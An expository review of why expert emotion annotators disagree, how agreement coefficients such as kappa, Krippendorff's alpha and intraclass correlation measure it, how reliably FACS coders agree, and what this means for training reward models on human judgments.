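# Disagreement among expert annotators of emotion and what it implies for reward models

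## Emotion labels, expert annotators and reward models

An emotion label is a word, number or code that a person attaches to a face, voice, text or patient to record a judgment about emotion. Psychologists use these labels as data, clinicians use related ones in diagnosis, and engineers train software on them. The people who assign the labels are called annotators or raters. Expert annotators have professional training or certification in the kind of judgment they are making, while crowdworkers, who are hired through online platforms, usually have neither. Experts can still disagree, and two psychiatrists can rate the same chatbot reply to a distressed user very differently and both be able to explain why.

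These differences now matter in practice because developers train AI systems on human judgments, largely through a reward model, which learns from those judgments to score an AI system's responses. Developers then train the system to score highly. When annotators disagree, someone has to decide what the reward model should learn, and a sensible decision depends on the kind of disagreement. If an annotator clicked the wrong label by accident, the label should be corrected, but a dispute between two schools of clinical practice probably needs different treatment.

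### What an emotion label refers to

Suppose a man loses his job and posts a photograph of his cleared desk with the caption "Free at last!" He feels frightened but wants to come across as cheerful, and a stranger who sees the post thinks he is bitter. "Fear", "joy" and "anger" are all defensible labels for the post, because the first describes what he felt, the second what he meant to express, and the third what an observer perceived. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) distinguishes between experience, a private state that an event sets off; expression, the attempt to share that state; and perception, a reader's interpretation of the attempt.

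Speech research shows how easily people can confuse the way a recording was produced, what a listener heard and what the speaker felt. For many collections of emotional speech, researchers asked people to sound angry or afraid and then used the instruction as the label. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* that such a label describes only how someone produced the recording. They call the choice among the three "label authority" and distinguish it from reliability, which is the consistency with which annotators apply a scheme. Even if a panel of listeners agreed perfectly, their labels would describe what they heard rather than what the speaker was asked to express.

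Of the three, annotators can supply only perceived emotion, because they have no direct access to what another person feels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes emotions as private states that an outside annotator has to infer from cues that may be implicit or depend on context. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) raises a further difficulty for annotators who label emotion from video, which is that some feelings never show and social norms lead people to display others they do not have. Some research teams collect first-party labels by asking people about their own posts, but those people are describing a possibly inaccurate memory of their own state rather than annotating.

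Rewording the question does not remove the limit. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers how intensely they thought the author had felt an emotion, but the answers were still readers' perceptions, now of something they could not observe. The wording does change what counts as a good answer, though. The instructions for *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of texts with emotion ratings, had one version that asked about the emotion the writer expressed and another that asked about the emotion the text would evoke in an average reader, rather than in the annotator. If two annotators interpret the question in these different ways without saying so, they can label a sentence differently even when they understand it identically.

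### Label formats and their experts

In the simplest format, the annotator picks one category from a list. A common short list has the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, while GoEmotions, a widely used set of Reddit comments, offers 27 emotions plus "neutral". A single choice suits software that requires one answer per item, but it can't record that a passage is both sad and angry, so many projects accept several labels at once. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) describes work in which three research assistants annotated Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They could give each sentence-length unit up to three of eight emotions, or mark explicitly that it held none.

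Annotators may also rate how strong an emotion is. In BRIGHTER, another data set that Öhman and colleagues examine, annotators of the English texts rate each of six emotions from 0 (absent) to 3. They can therefore agree that an emotion is present but disagree about its strength. In another format, annotators don't use named emotions but rate each item on continuous dimensions: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to agitated) and often dominance (the degree of control).

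The term "expert" is used loosely for all these formats, and there is no generally recognised licence for labelling emotion in text or speech. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) reports that speech research teams usually train crowdworkers or their own staff to choose from a preset list. The experts used in some language studies tend to be people with research training in a relevant subject such as psychology, linguistics or communication.

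Facial movement is the exception. Ekman and Wallace Friesen's Facial Action Coding System, published in 1978, breaks any expression down into numbered action units, which are visible movements that one or a few muscles produce. Action unit 12, for example, is the upward pull of the lip corners in a smile. Coders describe only the movements they saw, as Rosenberg explains in *FACS Background*. Whether a smile means happiness is a separate inference. Expertise in the system has a definite threshold. According to the Paul Ekman Group's page *Facial Action Coding System*, self-study takes about 50 to 100 hours, and anyone who wants to claim proficiency must pass a final test, which examines the same judgment the coder will later make.

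Clinical scales lie between these extremes. On scales such as the Young Mania Rating Scale and the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a psychiatrist, psychologist or other licensed clinician interviews and observes a patient, then scores a fixed set of items. Researchers have applied this format to AI systems by asking clinicians to score chatbot replies for qualities such as empathy or potential harm, typically on a five-point scale with a written description for each point. The clinicians' credentials fit this task less closely. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, note that clinical guidelines are meant for human professionals who care for a patient over time. The guidelines offer little direct help with grading one isolated piece of text. Research teams try to compensate with calibration sessions, in which the raters practise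 on sample replies and discuss where they differ.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some conflicting labels are mistakes. An annotator near the end of a long session might click "joy" instead of the neighbouring "anger", or see the word "happy" and miss the "not" in front of it. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) count misclicks and misread instructions as annotation errors and distinguish them from human label variation, the field's term for legitimate differences between people. Blank fields also belong with the errors, because careless data processing can make a skipped item look like one the annotator judged to be free of emotion.

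In other cases the item supports more than one reading. The text message "Fine, do what you want" may be angry, resigned or sincerely permissive, and nobody can tell which without the rest of the conversation. Two attentive annotators who share every definition may still label it differently. More context sometimes resolves the disagreement, but sometimes the writer was both angry and resigned.

Annotators also use scales differently. Two raters might agree about five supportive replies and rank them in the same order of warmth, yet one scores them from 3 to 5 and the other from 1 to 3. If the gap is constant, it is a rater offset, which means that one person consistently scores the same items higher or lower than another. Similarly, in multi-label formats, some annotators tick every emotion that might apply, while others tick only the obvious one. An offset disappears when raters choose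 the warmer of two replies, because each rater compares the replies on their own scale.

The last source of disagreement is a difference over what makes a good response. In interviews with Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave high marks for boundary-setting only to chatbot replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not from a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had read the text correctly and understood the scale, but they had different clinical frameworks, meaning the priorities by which a clinician judges a response. A difference of this kind can reverse the order of two replies, which an offset never does.

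Published classifications divide disagreement differently. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort it by whether it originates in the data, the task or the annotator, and separately by whether it is systematic or random. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish items that contain too little information from instructions that contain too little. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of the latter: in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", annotators may label Berlin as a place or as an organisation until the guidelines specify which to use for a city that stands for a government. Loose instructions are perhaps best seen as contributing to the other sources of disagreement, because annotators fill gaps in the guidelines with their own reading of the scale or their own standard.

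These sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice because they can all produce the same data, such as a 4 from one annotator and a 2 from another. Agreement coefficients summarize in one number how closely annotators match, but they do not show why annotators differ. The sources also need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, but withholding pay does not fix unclear items or instructions.

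### What repeat ratings can show

Having the same person label the same items again after an interval can begin to separate the sources of disagreement. This test-retest method measures how consistent annotators are with themselves, rather than with one another. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in calling this stability. A tired misclick is unlikely to recur on the same item a month later, whereas a severe rater will be severe again, and a psychiatrist who insists on an explicit disclaimer will still insist on it. If two people each repeat their own labels and still contradict each other, momentary inattention is a poor explanation.

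Repeat ratings can mislead. An annotator who misunderstood the instructions will repeat the mistake, so a stable label can still be wrong. A careful annotator may also read an ambiguous message as angry one month and resigned the next, which then looks like carelessness. After a short gap, annotators may remember their first answer, and after a long one, their understanding of the concept may shift. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed practice on how long to wait. Repeat ratings also cannot distinguish an offset from a difference of standard, since both persist. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the two raters rank the items in the same order, or asking them for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, has annotators explain their labels and later reassess both their own explanations and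 those of their colleagues. A label that its own annotator no longer accepts is probably an error, while one that the annotator still accepts is more likely to reflect real variation.

### From judgments to a trained assistant

The human judgments used to train AI assistants are mostly comparisons between replies. Suppose a user writes that their father died last week and that they cannot cry. A language model produces two replies. One explains that numbness is common in grief and asks how the user has been sleeping; the other offers condolences and lists counselling services. An annotator picks the better one. Some projects collect ratings on a scale instead of comparisons, or collect both.

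Developers then train the reward model on many such choices. It takes a user's message and one reply, and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the replies that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers usually use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model to convert the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Once the reward model works reasonably well, it can score replies that no annotator has read.

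In the final stage, the assistant writes replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of reply that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, but it depends on the same human choices.

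Before training starts, developers usually merge several annotators' answers into one, a step called aggregation. Xu and colleagues observe that the major public preference datasets contain either one annotator's choice or a single consensus label for each pair of replies. A pair on which annotators disagreed can therefore have the same label in the reward model's training data as a pair on which everyone agreed. Annotators take no part in the final stage, so they cannot point out the disagreement then.

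### Emotional support without an answer key

For some tasks, developers can check annotators' judgments or do without annotators, because a program either passes its tests or fails and a sum has one correct result. No such check exists for the two replies to the grieving user. Psychiatry rarely has a biological test that could settle such a question, as Jafari and colleagues explain, and relies on what patients report, what clinicians observe and what experts agree on. Someone who grades a chatbot reply has even less evidence, since they read only a short text and can't see the person's face, learn their history or meet them again. The same reply may help one reader and harm another for reasons hidden from the grader, and its effects may take months to appear. Following real users over time would supply some of the missing evidence, but it would not settle whether avoiding immediate harm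 should outweigh keeping a person willing to seek help again.

Clinicians' judgment therefore has to serve as the standard. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of an automated safety test, uses expert clinicians as its reference but acknowledges that the field lacks clear universal standards. The clinicians who worked on *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots handle conversations about adolescent mental health, met to calibrate their ratings and concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. They tried to set workable standards instead, but found it difficult to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

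## How agreement between annotators is measured

When expert judgment has to serve as the standard, researchers need evidence that other experts would give similar answers. They usually report an agreement coefficient, computed from items that two or more annotators labelled independently. Several coefficients are in common use, and they define chance and disagreement differently, so for the same ratings one can be negative while another is a perfect 1.

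### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of items to which two annotators gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would occur even if both annotators guessed. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why the share of chance matches varies between studies. The first is the number of categories, since people who pick at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. The second is how common each label is. If both annotators call 95% of items "neutral" and the rest "emotional", they would match on 90.5% of items even if they assigned those labels at random, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

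Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find Pₑ, researchers multiply the share of items to which the first annotator gave a label by the share to which the second did, then add up the products for all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The formula assumes that the same two annotators label every item, work independently and choose one label from a set of mutually exclusive ones. It counts all mismatches as equally serious.

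Suppose two clinicians sort 100 chatbot replies into "good" and "not good" and agree on 74. If each calls half the replies good, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each calls 80 replies good, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. In the first case, each clinician rejects 50 replies, and both reject the same 37. In the second, each rejects 20, but both reject only 7 of the same replies. This smaller overlap matters a good deal if the labels are meant to catch bad replies.

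### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each pair of labels a penalty, which usually grows either with the distance between them or with its square:

κ(weighted) = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average penalty for the labels the two annotators actually gave. Dₑ is the average penalty expected if each annotator kept the same proportion of each label but assigned them without regard to the items. The result depends on the penalties, and for emotion categories someone has to decide whether confusing joy with contentment is half as bad as confusing joy with disgust, or a tenth as bad.

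Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, but the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is calculated differently. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as the average difference between any two labels in the pooled data, whoever gave them. Alpha works for any number of annotators, and its measure of difference depends on the type of scale. For unordered categories, two labels either match or don't, while for an interval scale, which assumes equal steps between scores, the difference is squared. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers label twelve items with the numbers 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as names, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as an interval scale.

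Pooling has a large effect when one annotator is more severe than another. Suppose a psychiatrist rates four replies 4, 4, 5 and 4 for empathy, and a colleague rates them 2, 2, 3 and 2. They rank the replies identically but are always two points apart. Each squared difference is 4, so Dₒ = 4. The eight ratings form 28 pairs, whose squared differences average 2.71, so interval alpha is 1 − 4 / 2.71, or about −0.47. Alpha is negative because the two ratings of each reply come from different people and differ by two points, while many pairs in the pool come from the same person and differ by at most one point. Adding two points to each of the colleague's ratings would raise alpha to 1.

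Weighted kappa with squared penalties is 0.09 for these ratings, because Dₑ is computed from each psychiatrist's own mix of scores, so the offset raises expected disagreement as well as observed disagreement. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha's approach for checking whether a labelling procedure is reproducible. In a large project, one annotator typically labels each item, so it matters which annotator that is. This reasoning applies to projects that train on raw scores, but an alpha of −0.47 would be a misleading warning for a project that collects only comparisons, where offsets disappear.

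### Intraclass and concordance correlation

For numerical ratings, clinical researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variation in the ratings into differences between items, constant differences between raters, and a remainder that includes each rater's particular reaction to particular items. With n items and k raters, a standard analysis of variance yields one mean square for each part, here called B (items), J (raters) and E (remainder). The two forms that matter most for expert ratings are:

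ICC(2,1) = (B − E) / [B + (k − 1)E + k(J − E)/n]

ICC(2,k) = (B − E) / [B + (J − E)/n]

ICC(2,1) estimates the reliability of a single rater's scores, and ICC(2,k) estimates the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. Both assume that every rater scored every item, that the raters are a random sample from a larger population, and that the ratings are roughly normally distributed with equal steps between scores. Random sampling is a strong assumption when the raters are three psychiatrists whom a research team chose for their different backgrounds.

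Another version, ICC(3,1), drops the last term of the first formula. It measures consistency, so constant offsets between raters don't lower it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows that a consistency ICC higher than the absolute-agreement ICC indicates systematic differences between raters. For 265 people who rated the accuracy of six items, the mean squares in *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* give an ICC(2,1) of 0.31, and leaving out the rater term raises it to 0.39. Constant offsets therefore explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

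Some emotion projects collect a continuous trace, for instance by having annotators move a slider for arousal while a video plays. To compare two traces x and y, researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

An ordinary correlation is 1 whenever one trace rises and falls in exact proportion to the other. The concordance correlation is 1 only if the traces are identical, because a difference in their means or spread enlarges its denominator. It compares two annotators at a time, and outliers can distort it.

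The psychiatrists' four pairs of ratings show how far the choice of measure can matter.

| Measure | Value for 4, 4, 5, 4 against 2, 2, 3, 2 |
|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | −0.47 |
| Weighted kappa, squared penalties | 0.09 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.09 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.11 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1.00 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 1.00 |

### What averaging does to reliability

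The average of several raters is more reliable than a single rater, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater, then:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Jafari and colleagues report an ICC(2,1) of 0.269 for three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies. With k = 3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, which is the ICC(2,k) they report. On the guideline they use, 0.269 is "poor" and 0.525 is "fair".

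Reliability rises from 0.269 for a single psychiatrist to 0.525 for their average, although the psychiatrists agree with each other no more closely. The formula calculates the second figure from only the first and the number of raters. Averaging partly cancels individual peculiarities, so what the raters have in common makes up more of the result. Averaging ten such raters would give 0.79 and averaging thirty would give 0.92, but any two of them would still disagree as much as before. The average rating from the 265 people who rated accuracy had a reliability of 0.99.

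A high figure of this kind means that another panel from the same population would produce nearly the same averages, but not that the panel's members would accept them. If half of all clinicians wanted an explicit disclaimer in every reply and the other half considered disclaimers cold, a large panel would give very repeatable average scores, but those averages would reflect a compromise that neither half uses. Checking whether raters share a standard requires their individual scores.

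### Several labels, rare labels and missing answers

Plain kappa is not designed for items with more than one label, such as one that is both sad and angry. If one annotator ticks "sadness" and another ticks "sadness" and "anger", kappa counts a complete mismatch when each answer is treated as a single unit. Alpha can give partial credit if the researcher supplies a distance between sets. One common choice is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels the two annotators used, which makes the distance here one half. Artstein and Poesio warn that other distances are equally defensible and give different alphas for the same data. Krippendorff developed separate software for items with several labels, available from the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page. Coders of facial movement have their own index for sets of action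 units, but it does not correct for chance.

Many teams instead treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, but most emotions are absent from most items. Suppose two annotators each find disgust in 5 of 100 messages, and 2 of those messages are the same. They agree on 94% of the messages, mostly that disgust is absent, and kappa is 0.37. If 3 were the same, kappa would be 0.58. One message can change kappa by 0.21, so a kappa for a rare emotion means little without the counts. Artstein and Poesio nevertheless defend the low values, because when one label is very common, indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement, and only the rare label shows whether annotators can tell the categories apart.

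Missing answers cause problems mainly because of how researchers fill them in. For example, two annotators might label 80 messages with a kappa of 0.50, each finding anger in half. If both skip another 20 and the software records the blanks as "no anger", the 20 false matches raise kappa to 0.58. If only one annotator skips them and the other finds anger in 10, kappa falls to 0.40. Alpha avoids this problem by using only the ratings that exist. An item with one rating is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with, but an item with three ratings out of four still counts. No formula can correct for selective skipping, though. If annotators skip the messages they find hardest, the coefficient measures their agreement on the easier ones.

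### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually judge a coefficient against a threshold, such as 0.40, 0.67 or 0.80. The 0.40 threshold comes from medicine and psychology. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed labels for ranges of kappa, calling values from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", and Cicchetti later made 0.40 the line between "poor" and "fair". Jafari and colleagues apply Cicchetti's bands to their ICCs. The 0.67 and 0.80 thresholds come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and media. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested that researchers could treat data as reliable if agreement was above 0.80 and draw tentative conclusions if it was between 0.67 and 0.80. A 1996 article by Jean Carletta introduced these thresholds to computational linguistics, where researchers came to treat them almost as requirements. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff had offered 0.67 very cautiously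 and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

These numbers are conventions, not mathematical results, and the bands contradict one another. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" on Cicchetti's scale but "poor" on Koo and Li's, where the lowest boundary is 0.5. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses this Koo and Li scale, but *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* credits Koo and Li with bands that match Cicchetti's. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the Landis and Koch bands have no special authority for evaluating AI systems and proposes minimum alphas that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for deployment decisions. Linking the threshold to the consequences is sensible, but these minimums are also conventions.

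An agreement threshold is also a poor guide to whether a model can learn from the labels. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models performed well with very noisy labels if the noise had no pattern. Patterned disagreement did more damage, even when agreement was high, because a model can learn the pattern. An annotator's constant offset or clinical framework produces patterned disagreement, while misclicks generally don't.

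### Absolute Annotation Difference

Because agreement coefficients are often low in emotion research, *Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations* (Du and Hoste, 2025) proposes also reporting a simpler quantity, the Absolute Annotation Difference (AAD). For two ratings x and y of the same item, the AAD is |x − y|, and researchers look at the whole distribution of these differences. For named emotions, Du and Hoste place each category at its average valence and arousal and measure the straight-line distance between the categories the two annotators chose.

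Four trained college students labelled 94 YouTube clips of about ten seconds each, working from the text, the audio, the silent video, and all three together. For valence in text, interval alpha was 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.67, yet 93% of paired ratings were identical or one point apart on the five-point scale. The most frequent mismatch in emotion labels was between contentment and joy, at more than 10% of instances in every format. One annotator repeated the task after 114 and 290 days and matched their own earlier labels more often than different annotators matched each other.

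The distribution adds useful detail, but it can make agreement look better than it is. For arousal in text, 72% of paired ratings were within one point of each other, yet interval alpha was only 0.01, meaning that two ratings of the same clip were hardly closer than two picked at random from the whole set. AAD needs a chance baseline, because people choosing uniformly at random among five points would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The distance between named emotions can also understate disagreement. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated, so a serious confusion between them could count as a small difference.

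Du and Hoste found that alpha for valence was higher with all channels (0.52) than with audio alone (0.48), although slightly fewer ratings fell within one point. They suggest that the remaining disagreements may have been milder, but their percentages give a larger average squared difference for all channels (0.95) than for audio (0.91). The higher alpha must therefore come from a larger Dₑ, meaning that the annotators spread their valence ratings more widely when they had the full clip.

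With more than two annotators, Du and Hoste measure disagreement as the square root of the average squared difference between all pairs of labels. Three "positive" and two "neutral" labels then score 0.77, and replacing one "neutral" with "negative" raises the score to 1.26. An earlier method that counted only minority labels gave both sets the same score. Du and Hoste also trained a language model to predict four levels of disagreement from text, and its accuracy was 51.64% with the new score and 41.71% with the old one. The two scores give the model different targets, which weakens this comparison. F1, which gives more weight to rare levels than accuracy does, barely changed (32.3 against 32.1).

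### Choosing and reporting a coefficient

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), the most recent general guide, bases the choice of measure on the type of label, the number of annotators and whether any answers are missing. For two annotators, Cohen's kappa suits unordered categories and weighted kappa suits an ordered scale. Alpha covers larger or incomplete designs, and ICC or concordance correlation covers continuous scores. For very uneven labels, James mentions Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and tends to be more stable. The guide mistakenly equates alpha for two annotators and unordered categories with Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio show that in this case alpha is nearly identical to Scott's pi, which, unlike kappa, pools the two annotators' labels before estimating chance agreement.

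James asks researchers to report confidence intervals, the rater design, missing data, how common each label is, and the annotators' backgrounds and training. James also recommends publishing measures of label spread and examples of ambiguous items. The exact form of the coefficient should be reported too. For example, *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes its ICC(3,1) as a measure of "absolute consistency", although the formula it prints ignores constant offsets.

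Agreement between expert annotators can be misleading. Artstein and Poesio note that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what a study is for, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders could apply the written instructions. If annotators settle difficult items together during the task, their labels are no longer independent and the coefficient can't be interpreted. Many studies don't report enough for readers to check for these problems. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure, though the papers were chosen to cover known problems and were not a random sample.

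## Coding facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System

Coders who use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) share a manual and a certification test, so they are better placed to agree than most annotators of emotion. As a result, they agree fairly well, though much better on some movements than on others. However, they are agreeing on how a face moved, and facial movements are only loosely linked to emotions.

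### From a face to a list of codes

FACS has 44 action units. The inner end of the eyebrow rises in unit 1, the outer end in unit 2, the upper eyelid in unit 5 and the cheek in unit 6. A coder compares the face with the same person's neutral face, looks for the changes that the manual lists for each unit, and scores the unit only if those changes meet its minimum criteria. The comparison matters because some people's lip corners turn down at rest. Correia-Caeiro, Burrows and colleagues (2022) point out in *CalliFACS*, an adaptation of the system for marmosets, that a coder who has only a photograph might mistake this for unit 15, in which a muscle pulls the lip corners down. Coders don't score muscle activity that is too weak to change the face visibly.

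The coder then grades each unit's intensity from A to E, where A is a trace, B slight, C marked, D severe and E the maximum. A smile coded 6B+12C combines a slight cheek raise with a marked lip corner pull. In video, coders may also record when each movement starts, peaks and ends.

A coder needs an agreement of at least 0.70 with expert codes to pass the certification test. One minute of video can take up to two hours to code, according to Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019) in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*. Their own coders needed 10 to 15 minutes for a single posed expression.

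Natural conversation can take even longer to code. Schneider, Zerbini and colleagues (2025), in *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient*, filmed 52 medical students in simulated consultations of about seven minutes, and each consultation took roughly 20 hours to code. Coding the whole set once therefore takes more than 1,000 hours, which helps explain why few teams code everything twice. Schneider and colleagues had 30 seconds from each of a fifth of the videos coded a second time, or about 5 minutes out of 6 hours. Many published agreement figures for FACS come from similarly small samples.

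### The agreement index

FACS coders usually measure agreement with an index of their own, sometimes called Wexler's index:

agreement = 2 × (number of units both coders scored) / (total number of units scored by the two coders)

Suppose one coder scores units 1, 2, 5 and 12 (raised brows, raised upper eyelids and a smile), and another scores 1, 2 and 12. The index doubles the three units they share and divides by the seven scores they gave in total, which gives 6 / 7, or 0.86. Units that neither coder scored don't count. Most of the 44 units are absent from any one face, so if shared absences counted as matches, almost any two coders would show high agreement. These two would agree on 43 of 44 units, or 98%.

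The index's main weakness is that it does not correct for chance agreement. In a set of broad smiles, a coder could record units 6, 12 and 25 (parted lips) for every face without looking. If a careful colleague found those three units and one other, the inattentive coder would also score 0.86. The risk is greatest when all the faces in a study make similar movements.

The index also depends on how much the face moves. If one coder scores unit 12 and the other scores 6 and 12, their single disagreement lowers the index to 0.67. The same disagreement on a face where they share seven units lowers it only to 0.93. If neither coder scores anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the researcher has to decide how to treat the item. The index doesn't measure intensity or timing, so intensity scores of A and E for the same unit count as a perfect match. Researchers measure agreement on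 intensity and timing with the intraclass correlation and with kappa computed frame by frame.

Engineers use the same calculation, called F1, to test facial-coding software. Skiendziel and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.67, just below the pass mark for people, for an earlier version of the commercial program FaceReader measured against human coders.

### How closely certified coders agree

Agreement is highest when the people on camera have been told exactly what to do with their faces. Skiendziel and colleagues used photographs of 80 people copying reference pictures of six emotions. The people could practice with a mirror, and a certified FACS trainer was there to help. Two coders each scored the same 50 photographs, and the agreement index was 0.83.

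Professional actors who chose their own expressions were harder to code. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used 604 photographs of actors responding to written scenarios. Three certified coders scored the photographs, and in the 211 checked for agreement the median index was 0.71, with an interquartile range of 0.54 to 0.80. An index of 0.54 is roughly what two coders get when one scores five units, the other scores six and they share three. Median agreement was 0.53 for poses of sadness, 0.57 for fear and 0.77 for surprise.

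Le Mau and colleagues consider 0.71 lower than ideal but in line with earlier work, and they cite a mean kappa of 0.70 for RU-FACS, a collection of undirected expressions. This comparison slightly favors their 0.71, because kappa subtracts chance agreement and the index doesn't. They also quote kappas for individual units in RU-FACS that range from 0.00 to 0.64. These values can't average 0.70, so the mean must come from a different analysis. Even so, the range suggests that a respectable average can include units on which coders agree no better than chance.

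Coders of video must also judge when each movement begins. *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets* (Hyniewska, Sato and colleagues, 2019) used hidden-camera recordings of airline passengers reporting lost luggage. One certified coder scored the clips and a second scored 12% of them. Their mean frame-by-frame kappa was 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.18, but kappa was only 0.21 to 0.40 for unit 20, a sideways stretch of the lips. Frame-by-frame kappa is lower when two coders see the same movement but disagree about when it began.

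Coding only the peak of each expression avoids much of this. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, two coders scored the peaks of people's expressions as they watched emotional films and agreed with a kappa of 0.84. For the posed sequences in the Extended Cohn-Kanade database, Le Mau and colleagues quote a mean kappa of 0.82 for peaks and 0.75 for individual frames.

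Sayette, Cohn and colleagues (2001) ran the classic test of FACS on spontaneous expression in *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*. Two certified coders independently scored video from three laboratory studies that provoked reactions with smells, social stress or cues for nicotine craving. Overall, reliability was good to excellent for the occurrence, intensity and timing of action units. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) are more cautious about timing and intensity in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*. They cite the 2001 paper when they call agreement on timing very hard to achieve, and they follow its suggestion to use three intensity levels instead of five. Coders may agree more easily on the intensity of smiles. In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, two coders graded 35 expressions and reached intraclass correlations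 of 0.83 for action unit 6 and 0.86 for action unit 12.

Scherer and colleagues also report how much certified coders differed before the research team selected among them, which is rarely reported. They recruited fifteen certified coders and gave each group of three the same eight recordings of an actor. Three coders had an average agreement below 0.60 with the other two in their group, and the team dropped them. Another left for private reasons. The remaining eleven averaged 0.75, with a range of 0.65 to 0.87, and then coded the study's videos alone, one coder per video. A fifth of the certified coders therefore fell well short of the certification standard on new material, although each coder's figure also depends on who the other two in the group were.

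Consensus coding can similarly raise a published agreement figure. In *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, Gunnery, Naumova and colleagues (2017) had one coder score 20-second clips of eight patients, frame by frame, while a second coder scored two of the eight. The coders reached acceptable agreement on every unit they had both found except unit 14, the dimpler, which tightens the corners of the mouth. They then settled unit 14 by consensus for all eight patients. The reported mean kappa of 0.74 includes those consensus codes. If it averages the 11 units that both coders found, and the consensus codes match perfectly, the other ten average about 0.71. If the original kappa for unit 14 had been 0.30, for example, the mean without consensus would have been 0.68. The effect on the average is modest, but readers using the unit 14 results have no measure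 of how reliably two coders can identify it independently.

| Study | Material | Coded by more than one person | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiendziel and colleagues | Photographs of coached poses | 50 of 640 | Index 0.83 |
| Le Mau and colleagues | Photographs of actors' own poses | 211 of 604 | Median index 0.71 |
| Scherer and colleagues | Video of actors' brief outbursts | Eight trial recordings per group | 0.65 to 0.87 after selection |
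| Schneider and colleagues | Video of simulated consultations | 30 seconds from 20% of videos | Index 0.905 |
| Hyniewska and colleagues | Hidden-camera video | 12% of videos | Mean kappa 0.66 |
| Gunnery and colleagues | Video of patients telling a story | 2 of 8 patients | Mean kappa 0.74, partly by consensus |

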